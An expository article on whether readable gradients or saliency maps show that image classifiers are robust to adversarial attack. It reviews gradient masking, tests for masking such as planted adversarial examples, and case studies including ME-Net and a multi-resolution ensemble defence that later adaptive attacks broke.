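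When the true derivative gives no picture, one has to substitute another. If a defence g returns an image close to its input, Athalye and colleagues skip g on the backward pass and use the gradient of the classifier f at the processed image g(x). The resulting map is the one f would have without the defence. It is noisy if f is a standard network and readable if f is adversarially trained, so it is not evidence about g.

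With stochastic gradients, each backward pass gives the map for a different random draw. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off units in every layer. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step, which reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The same averaging should also make the map cleaner, as it does in SmoothGrad, although here the noise comes from the defence. A randomised defence with no robustness could therefore give a noisy map from a single pass and a fairly clean one after averaging.

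Averaging can also leave the map almost blank. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) trained networks with random weights to spread their sensitivity evenly over all pixels, reasoning that a network that relies on a few pixels is easy to attack. One of their penalties scales the gradient to length 1, averages it over random draws of the weights, and sums the squares of the entries. This penalty is lowest when the gradients from different draws cancel. If the training succeeded completely and the gradients had similar lengths, the averaged map would be almost blank. Bender and colleagues report that their penalties improve robustness, but a reviewer who expected a readable map would reject such a network even if it were robust.

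Vanishing gradients can be invisible in a saliency map, because researchers usually rescale maps so that the brightest pixel is white. If each pass through a loop halves every derivative, fifty passes shrink them by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but the rescaled map stays the same. An ℓ∞ attack isn't affected either, since it uses only the signs of the derivatives. After about 150 passes, single-precision arithmetic rounds the derivatives to zero, and both the map and the attack fail. In a real purification loop such as PixelDefend's, the derivatives are unlikely to shrink or grow evenly, so the map would more likely show a few bright pixels on a dark background than be uniformly faint.

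### Noisy maps with usable gradients

A noisy saliency map doesn't show that a network obfuscates its gradients, because standard networks also have noisy maps, and attackers can easily use their gradients to cause errors. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) attacked CIFAR-10 networks in several ways. The table shows their accuracy under attack. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different images. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences that Gomes identified as masking their gradients.

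| Network | One step, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on one-step attacks, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
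| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The standard network's gradient changes direction so quickly that a single large step often fails, but PGD recomputes the gradient at every step and fools the network on every image.

A readable attack with a very large perturbation budget is also weak evidence against masking. When such an attack turns a dog into a recognisable cat, it shows that the gradients are useful over a long distance, but they may still fail to lead to the nearest errors, within 8/255. For example, PGD without a limit reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy to zero, so its gradients work over large distances. Within 8/255, however, PGD left accuracy at 67.5% and AutoAttack left it at 39.0%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 28.5% of the test images. These figures measure only whether the attacks succeeded, not what the altered images looked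 like. PGD may work better with a larger budget because attackers usually take larger steps, which can jump over small bumps in the loss that trap smaller steps.

Readability and masking can therefore occur in any combination:

| Map | Gradients usable within the budget | Gradients masked |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or blank | Standard network | Thermometer encoding |
| Readable | Network trained on PGD | Possible by construction |

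Thermometer encoding gives a blank map. Hyperprior, a learned image compressor, is a more likely example of masked gradients with a noisy map. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed it in front of an ImageNet classifier, and the combination kept 78.92% accuracy against 400 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. When they replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers, it kept 79.22%, so the real gradient helped the attacker barely more than noise did.

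A gradient that is useless to an attacker can still produce a readable saliency map, because the map shows the sizes of the derivatives and an ℓ∞ attack uses their signs. For example, the network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with a budget of 1/255 had readable gradients but almost no accuracy at 8/255. If a defence gave each derivative a random sign during the backward pass, each step of PGD would move the pixels in random directions. The saliency map and every prediction would stay exactly the same, so the map would still be readable and the network would still be fragile, even though its gradients were masked.

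Nobody would seriously propose this defence. The closest real parallel so far is NegLS, the privacy defence. Its gradients clearly showed a face, yet the usual attack rarely worked until Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss. The multi-resolution defence and ME-Net are more direct tests of whether readable gradients can accompany a failed attack (see "What happened when readable gradients were offered as evidence for a defence?").

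### How much should a readable map raise confidence?

Suppose that 10% of new defences are robust, and that 90% of the robust ones but only 30% of the fragile ones have a readable map. These numbers are invented. Of 100 new defences, 10 are robust and 9 of those have readable maps. The other 90 are fragile, and 27 of them have readable maps. The probability that a defence with a readable map is robust is therefore

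9 / (9 + 27) = 0.25

The map raises the probability that the defence is robust from 10% to 25%, so the defence is still three times as likely to be fragile. Under the same assumptions, a noisy map would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability from 10% to about 1.6%.

The result depends heavily on the probability of robustness assumed before seeing the map. Two of the nine defences in Athalye and colleagues' sample held up. If we start from that rate, a readable map would raise the probability of robustness from 22% to 46%. But both of those defences were forms of adversarial training, so the starting probability should probably be lower for a defence based on a different idea.

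The 30% is harder to estimate. By the time anyone consults the map, the defence has usually survived PGD, which would already have eliminated fragile networks with usable gradients. The relevant figure is therefore the share of the remaining fragile networks, those with masked gradients, that have readable maps. We have no good estimate of this share, although the conclusion depends heavily on it, as in the earlier example of 100 defended networks. The share could also rise if designers began to select defences for their readable maps.

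### Tests that run an attack

The established tests for masking involve running attacks and checking for results that should not occur if the gradients were useful. Boenisch and colleagues list seven expectations for useful gradients, including that PGD should beat a one-step attack and that more steps should strengthen an attack. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) check their own defence against several of these expectations and also run PGD for up to 1,000 steps.

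Gradient-free attacks provide one such test. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, plus the gradient, so it should do at least as well. If random search or adversarial examples made for another network succeed more often than PGD, the gradient is misleading PGD. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training failed this test. Its accuracy was 80% under its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% on examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to 30%.

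Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because gradient-free attacks are often weak. Accuracy on Adversarial Interpolation was nearly the same under SPSA (73.0%) and PGD (73.5%), but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0%. SPSA and PGD had both missed a large share of the adversarial examples.

Another test increases the perturbation budget. An effective attack should do at least as well with a larger budget, and usually much better. With no limit, it should always succeed, since the attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 29.5% to 8.0% for the network trained on PGD, but only from 73.5% to 70.0% for Adversarial Interpolation, which still had 4.0% accuracy with no limit. For the network trained on one-step attacks, accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 77.0% to 88.5% as the budget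 doubled, even though the network classified only 71.0% of unmodified images correctly. The unlimited attack is a crude check, since Feature Scatter passed it.

Loss-surface plots show why an attack might get stuck. The researcher picks one or two directions in the space of images, moves the image along them in small steps, and plots the loss at each point. Gomes did this along the gradient. For an undefended network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. For a robust network without masked gradients, it rose slowly. For networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a one-step attack would overshoot the peak. Such a plot covers only one or two of thousands of directions, and the loss may not be smooth in the others even if it is smooth in those.

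### Planting an adversarial example

None of these tests shows whether an attack failed because there was no adversarial example to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) remove this uncertainty in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it.

1. Take a test image. Generate random altered copies well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one exactly at its limit.
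2. Run the original and all the copies through the defended network, and record the values that reach its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Each copy at the limit is now an adversarial example for the modified network. Run the original attack on this network and record whether it finds any adversarial example within the budget.
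5. As a control, try about as many random changes as the attack made queries to the network.

The modified network keeps every layer before the last, so a defence that masks gradients in those layers will normally still mask them. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer to match the original range of scores, because some attacks fail when scores are very large or small. To pass, an attack has to succeed on at least 95% of the images and do substantially better than the random control.

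They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Nine of those 11 had already been broken, and the test helped to expose the other two. The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence found the planted example only 4% of the time, and its code let the network's batch normalisation change during the attack. With that fixed and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, is meant to detect and reject adversarial examples, but the original attack did not account for the detector. An attack that did reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

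The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move inputs away from the network's predicted class instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected a mistake, which was counted as a failed attack. The test missed this bug because the modified network always starts with the right answer. In Feature Scatter's evaluation, the planted examples were too easy, and random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

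The position of the new decision boundary partly determines how hard the planted example is to find. Three attacks on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary closer to the planted example, the two weaker attacks found the example less often, while the strongest still found it every time. But a good attack can fail a test that is too hard. In four cases, an improved attack broke the defence and still failed the test.

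The planted-example test evaluates the attack, not the defence. If the attack misses the planted examples, the reported robustness cannot be trusted, although the network might still be robust. Finding them is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the result, because the real adversarial examples may be harder to find. Unlike a saliency map, the test shows whether an attack succeeds on a network almost identical to the defended one when an error certainly exists.

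### Can a single number measure masking?

Gomes wanted a measure that would be cheaper than a strong attack and show degrees of masking, and tried five:

- the average length of the loss gradient;
- the cosine between the perturbations found by a one-step attack and by PGD;
- the average cosine between PGD's perturbations in successive steps;
- the error from treating the network as linear near the image;
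- the agreement between the gradient at the image and at the nearest decision boundary.

Gomes judged the measures mainly by how well they tracked the gap between a network's accuracy under a one-step attack and its accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. The two cosine similarities between perturbations worked best, and the agreement with the boundary worked worst.

The cosine between one-step and PGD perturbations can't separate networks with masked gradients from standard ones. With a budget of 8/255, the cosine was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD and 0.07 for the one trained on one-step attacks, but it was also 0.06 for the standard ResNet-18. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, which were both far more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack, had higher values of 0.45 and 0.48. The standard network's gap between one-step and AutoAttack accuracy was 43 percentage points, which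 was also larger than theirs.

So the cosine mostly measures how quickly the gradient turns as the image changes. A low value explains why one-step attacks fail but doesn't mean that PGD will fail. The value also changes with the length of ordinary training. A ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) scored 0.29, compared with 0.06 after 100 epochs. Gomes recommends comparing a defence with a known robust network of the same architecture. This comparison would flag a suspicious defence, but a standard network would look just as suspicious.

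### How defence papers checked for masking in 2025

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) defend a fixed ImageNet classifier by first passing each image through small random filters. They train four filters so that the gradients through different filters point in unrelated directions, which is meant to stop an attacker from finding one perturbation that works for all of them. If the four gradients were perpendicular and equal in length, their average would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each. An attacker who averages them should therefore still make progress, but more slowly.

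This design deliberately makes averaging over its randomness less useful, so checking for masking is especially important. PGD left a ResNet with 76.19% accuracy at 4/255 when attackers ignored the filters, and 53.78% when they averaged over the randomness. Skipping the filters on the backward pass as well weakened the attack, leaving 60.19%. This is some evidence against masking, because an unmasked gradient should work better than a crude substitute.

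Two other checks by Guesmi and Shafique are much weaker than they look. One compares the computed slope in random directions with the change in the loss after a small step. The typical difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they take as evidence of informative gradients. But the median length of the gradient was 1.67, and in an image with 150,528 values, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The difference was about as large as the slope itself. Even a perfect match would show only that the derivative is correct, and a correct derivative can still mislead an attacker.

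The other check is a loss-surface plot, which looks smooth. The plot extends a Euclidean distance of 3/255, or about 0.012, from the image along each of two random directions. An attack that changes every pixel value by 4/255 moves the image by about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far. Almost any differentiable function looks flat over a distance as small as the plot's.

Räber and colleagues used more informative checks on defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. Besides the random-gradient control, they trained a separate network to imitate each compressor and used its gradient in the attack. At 4/255, this reduced Hyperprior's accuracy to 0.98%, compared with 78.84% under the original white-box attack. Even an attacker who didn't know about the compressor and targeted only the classifier reduced accuracy to 48.76%, so the original white-box attack had clearly failed.

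CRDR, a compressor that can fill in realistic detail, behaved differently. At high realism and 4/255, PGD left 35.88% accuracy with the true gradient and 47.62% with the imitation's gradient. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes attacks harder without adding to the masking. Their loss-surface plots partly support this, because the surface was about equally uneven at high and low realism, though far more uneven than for the bare classifier. But the PGD attacks used only ten steps. In a smaller test with 400 steps, accuracy at high realism fell to 19.22% at 4/255 and 6.46% at 8/255. Realism still helped, since accuracy at low realism was only 7.68% and 1.52%, but much of the apparent robustness had come from stopping the attack early.

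Räber and colleagues also noticed that perturbations from white-box PGD tended to follow object edges. A compressor has to preserve edges to rebuild a convincing image, and the attacker's gradient passes back through the compressor. Edges in a saliency map of such a system could therefore come from the compressor, even if the classifier behind it is a standard network.

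## What happened when readable gradients were offered as evidence for a defence?

Several designers of defences have cited readable gradients or perturbations as evidence that their networks were robust. When other researchers designed attacks specifically for some of these defences, measured robustness fell sharply, in the best-known case from 48% to 14%. Nobody could have predicted the size of these falls from images of the gradients or perturbations.

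### A better map on top of adversarial training

*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (Liu and JaJa, 2018) presents a highly interpretable gradient map as one result of its defence. The defence adds an attention module to adversarial training, giving more weight to the parts of the image whose features best match those used for the final decision. It also penalises the network for computing different features for an image and its attacked copy. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network kept 44.54% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD, compared with 38.64% for adversarial training alone. In a wider network the gain was smaller, from 37.20% to 40.67%.

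The map adds little to this case, because adversarial training alone produces readable gradients. The gain of three to six percentage points needs evidence, and a map cannot show a gain of that size. Aggarwal and colleagues found readable gradients in networks with very different robust accuracies.

### ME-Net and its rebuilt images

ME-Net relied more directly on how perturbations look. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, reasoned that people recognise objects by the global structure of an image, whereas adversarial perturbations are local. Their defence therefore damages each image at random and rebuilds it before classification:

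1. Set each pixel to zero with a fixed probability.
2. Treat the result as a matrix with missing entries, and estimate the full matrix on the assumption that its rows are mixtures of a few patterns.
3. Classify the rebuilt image.

The assumption fits small photographs fairly well. In most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five patterns account for 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared values).

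The rebuilding step has no usable derivative, so Yang and colleagues attacked ME-Net with PGD but skipped the preprocessing on the backward pass. After 1,000 steps with perturbations of up to 8/255, ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 52.8% with it, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. Without adversarial training, going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered ME-Net's accuracy by less than a percentage point, which made the attack look as if it had converged.

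Yang and colleagues also compared a clean image with its attacked copy, before and after rebuilding. The difference was spread over the whole picture before rebuilding but followed the main structure of the scene afterwards. They called the latter well aligned with human perception and expected ME-Net to be more robust for that reason. But rebuilding could produce this result whatever the classifier has learned, because it expresses each image through a few dominant patterns, and the difference between two rebuilt images will consist largely of those patterns.

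One of their own attacks gave evidence against this. It projected the gradient onto the image's main patterns to concentrate the perturbation on global structure. ME-Net kept 64.9% accuracy under this attack, compared with 40.8% under the unrestricted one, so much of the unrestricted attack's damage must have come from changes outside the structure that people recognise.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined ME-Net and twelve other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The original attack on ME-Net computed each gradient for a single random choice of missing pixels, which made the gradients noisy. Restarting an attack many times helps little if every attempt follows noisy gradients, so they averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at each step. This reduced accuracy from 35% to 15% in a version of ME-Net with a faster rebuilding method. Accuracy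 fell to 13% in a network with the slower method that Yang and colleagues had mainly used.

With adversarial training, the faster version's accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak to find the worst perturbations.

While looking for bugs in their own code, they attacked the classifier without the preprocessing. They could not push its accuracy below 10% at 8/255, and they found its gradients highly interpretable, even though it had never trained on attacked images. Training on damaged and rebuilt images had apparently given it both readable gradients and some real robustness. The gradients were a sign that the network was unusual, but the claim of 40.8% was still wrong.

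### Readable, usable gradients and a badly aimed attack

A defence by Yin and colleagues, tested in the same study, failed without any sign of gradient masking. It trains one detector per class to accept clean images of that class and reject attacked images of other classes. An ordinary classifier predicts a class, and the system rejects the image unless the detector for that class accepts it. Yin and colleagues showed that perturbing an image without limit to raise a detector's score produced a recognisable image of that detector's class.

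Their attack nevertheless missed many adversarial examples because, once the classifier was wrong, it raised the score of whichever detector for an incorrect class already scored highest. That detector might not match the classifier's output, and fooling the truck detector is useless if the classifier outputs "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, made the classifier output it, and then raised the score of the matching detector. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, this reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence, which classifies with the detectors alone, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

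In this case, a reader could have correctly inferred from the readable images that the gradients were usable. The reported robustness was still 18 or 19 percentage points too high, because the attack optimised the wrong quantity.

Tramèr and colleagues nonetheless cited readability as one reason to believe that their own final figures were nearly right. They also cited the simplicity of the defence and the attack, and the small effect of more steps and restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. Readability thus supplemented a strong attack. Four years later, Tramèr and Carlini helped to attack a defence whose supporting argument relied more on readability.

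### One image at four resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They built a defence to support this hypothesis.

The defence shows the network several versions of each image at once. It copies a 32-by-32 CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them as twelve colour channels. Each copy also gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye. They adapted a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet to this input and trained it further on ordinary CIFAR images.

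They then added a simple classifier to each of the network's intermediate layers. When an attack changed the network's output from "dog" to "car", most of these classifiers still predicted "dog", and the probability of "car" rose only in the last few layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combined the layers' predictions. But the experiment doesn't show that the combination is safe, because an attack optimised against one layer doesn't have to fool the others. An attacker who knows about the defence would optimise against all of them together.

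An average of the layers' scores would be easy to fool, because one extreme score can dominate it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the average with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose that an attack has affected only the last of three layers:

| Layer | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Last | 2 | 20 | 1 |

The average scores are 4.3 for dog, 8.7 for cat and 1.7 for car, so the average gives "cat". CrossMax works as follows.

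1. Subtract the highest score in each row from that row. The rows become (0, −2, −4), (0, −3, −3) and (−18, 0, −19).
2. Subtract the highest value in each column from that column. This gives (0, −2, −1), (0, −3, 0) and (−18, 0, −16).
3. Take the middle value in each column. Dog gets 0, cat −2 and car −1, so the answer is "dog". (For the many layers of a real network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the third-highest value.)

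This rule can also mask gradients. The final score for cat, −2, depends only on the early layer. A small change in the middle layer's scores doesn't affect the final score, so the final score's gradient contains no information about how to change the middle layer's prediction. Once the ranking changes, the gradient switches abruptly to another layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this switching as an advantage because the attacker faces a moving target, but it can make adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer.

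### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks. Their best system used CrossMax both to combine the layers within each of three networks and to combine the networks themselves. Without adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The best entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, had 73.71% and 42.67%. A little adversarial training with a one-step attack raised their system's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%.

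The results warranted caution even before anyone designed a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The version of AutoAttack for randomised networks consists of two gradient-based attacks and omits the gradient-free random search, so masked gradients could weaken the whole test.

The headline figures were also higher than the accuracies reported for the individual attacks. On CIFAR-100, the lower of the two individual accuracies was 37.32%. If an image counted as broken whenever either attack succeeded, the overall figure could not be higher than that. The headline figures probably come from classifying the attacked images again with new random noise. This is defensible for a randomised defence, which may misclassify an image once by chance. By the stricter count, however, the system was behind the CIFAR-100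 leader instead of more than five points ahead.

The most striking evidence was a set of images that Fort and Lakshminarayanan made by following the network's gradient for 400 steps with a budget of 128/255. A pear turned into two apples, and a cloud into a snowy mountain. Starting from a plain grey image, the same method produced recognisable pictures of the CIFAR-100 classes, but only noise on an ordinary ResNet-152. However, a budget of 128/255 is large enough to turn every pixel mid-grey, so an attacker can erase the photograph and draw a new one. The pictures therefore show little about robustness to changes of up to 8/255.

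Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own comparison also doesn't support using readability to rank networks by robustness. They applied the method to the most robust CIFAR-100 network on the leaderboard, which was adversarially trained, and got suggestive patterns but no real images. The network that produced the better images was apparently the multi-resolution one without the combined layers. Even before anyone attacked the defence more strongly, they gave that network's robust accuracy as 25.00%, compared with 42.67% for the leaderboard network.

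### An attack designed for the defence

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, considered the readable images perhaps the most convincing evidence for the defence. The success of an unbounded attack suggested that the gradients were usable, and the network seemed to rely on features that people recognise, as other robust networks do. They retrained the defence with the released code, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

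Two established checks then suggested gradient masking. First, the loss surface was full of extremely large spikes. Fixing the random noise made it much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained, and averaging over the noise smoothed it partly. Second, Zhang and colleagues planted adversarial examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed, and the original attack found an adversarial example in only 60% of the tests. Every test contains one by construction, so each failure showed that the attack was too weak.

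Their own attack combined known techniques:

1. Replace CrossMax with a plain average, and run PGD on this simplified network.
2. At each step, average the gradient over several draws of the random noise.
3. Use the resulting images against the real defence, and improve them with a few more steps of PGD on it.
4. Repeat the last stage several times, and test the successful images again with new noise.

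The table shows the accuracy remaining on 100 test images at 8/255. The paper's first version contained an error that affected its final result.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the defence, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the simplified network | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
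| Full attack, first version | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Full attack, corrected | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The drop from 54.0% to 32.6% is good evidence of masking, because images made for a different network worked better than a direct attack. These intermediate figures come from the first version, but the error was in code that chained several rounds of attack together, so it probably did not affect the figures.

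Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also checked for gradient masking. When they replaced CrossMax with a plain average in a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training, robust accuracy was still 40.62%, compared with 57.81% with CrossMax. They concluded that CrossMax was probably not masking gradients by accident, but they tested each network only with attacks on that network, and the random noise could have weakened both attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by using images from the simplified network to attack the full defence. They note that Schlarmann, Croce and Hein described a similar attack at about the same time.

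### The error and Fort's reply

Fort (2025) explained the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The code limited the perturbation to 8/255 within each round, but it measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow by another 8/255 every round. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160/255. One image in the note has a clearly visible change of about 83/255.

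Jie Zhang confirmed the problem by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. With the limit enforced, the attack left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Both figures come from 100 images, so their sampling error is about three percentage points. Still, the corrected attack removed 82% of the accuracy that AutoAttack had left on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100.

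Fort objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a demonstration version of the defence. Against a stronger version that combined all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, Fort's own properly limited attack left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure reported as preliminary in the note. Zhang and colleagues had used the released code because the larger models and their training code were not public. Under AutoAttack, the original test, their CIFAR-100 network scored 47.9%, almost the same as the 48.16% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed. Even a robust accuracy a little over 20% would be less than half of that claim. The versions with light adversarial training were not re-evaluated, so their figures of 78.13% and 51.28% still come from the original attacks.

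Fort also questioned what should count as a successful attack. Robust accuracy assumes that a change of up to 8/255 never alters what a person sees. According to Fort, attacks on the strong version often did alter what a person sees, even within that limit. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people mistook an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the network had.

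This observation is interesting, but it is weak evidence. CIFAR images are tiny and often ambiguous, and the note doesn't report how the audience would have labelled the original images from the same list. Two chosen examples also can't show how often the effect occurs, and it would have to be very common to support the original claim. On CIFAR-100, the corrected attack lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 13.6%, a loss of 50.5 percentage points. Getting back to 47.9% would require discounting 34.3 of those points, so about two-thirds of the images that the attack made the model misclassify would have to look like the wrong class to people. In their corrected version, Zhang and colleagues found that the perturbations were readable only in some cases.

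A proper test would show people a random sample of attacked images, mixed with the originals and with attacks on an ordinary network, and let them choose from all the classes. Ross and Doshi-Velez took a small step towards this by having people label altered digits.

### Where the readable images came from

The defence appears to have some robustness. An undefended network normally keeps almost no accuracy at 8/255, whereas this one kept 10.9% and 13.6% under the best attack that Zhang and colleagues tried. ME-Net's classifier also had readable gradients and kept roughly 10% accuracy. Both networks learned from randomly altered images, which may have made them slightly robust and their gradients more readable.

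The readable images may also have come partly from the way the attacker computed them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that they could get readable images from ordinary, undefended classifiers by changing how they described the perturbation. A standard attack adjusts each pixel separately. They instead wrote the perturbation as a sum of layers with different resolutions,

P = P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄

where P_r is an image of r by r pixels, enlarged to full size, and they adjusted all the layers together. The attacker gains no new perturbations this way, because P₂₂₄ alone can express every possible image. But the search takes a different route.

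To see why the route matters in a simplified case, suppose a coarse layer has one value for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Within one block, let each of the 64 pixel derivatives be 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. In a saliency map, the noise would hide the shared value of 1. The derivative for the coarse value is the sum of the pixel derivatives, to which the shared value contributes 64 and the noise typically contributes about 40 in either direction. A step on the coarse layer therefore usually moves the whole block in the shared direction, so broad shapes emerge even though the pixel gradient looks like noise.

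Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this method on seven ImageNet classifiers at once, adding random noise and shifts at every step, and produced recognisable pictures of the target classes. They also tested the parts of the method one at a time on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, using a caption about the University of Cambridge. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random noise at each step produced a hint of structure, random shifts made the buildings recognisable, and adding all the resolutions made the picture fully readable. The picture became readable without any change to CLIP or its robustness.

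The multi-resolution defence includes the same ingredients. It adds noise, shifts the image and feeds the network coarse copies, so even an attacker who adjusts single pixels gets a gradient that has passed back through all these steps. One cell of the 4-by-4 copy covers 8 by 8 pixels of a CIFAR image. If shrinking the image averages each block, the cell contributes equally to the derivatives of all 64 pixels. Part of the gradient is then smooth whatever the network has learned. Because the noise and shifts change at every step, an attack of 400 steps averages over many draws, much as SmoothGrad does.

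This makes the comparison with the ordinary ResNet-152 unfair. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked that network without noise, shifts or coarse copies, while the defended network had all three built in. A fairer control would apply the multi-resolution attack to both networks, with the same noise and shifts. If the ordinary network's pictures were just as readable, the readability would come from the attack method and would not be evidence for the defence.
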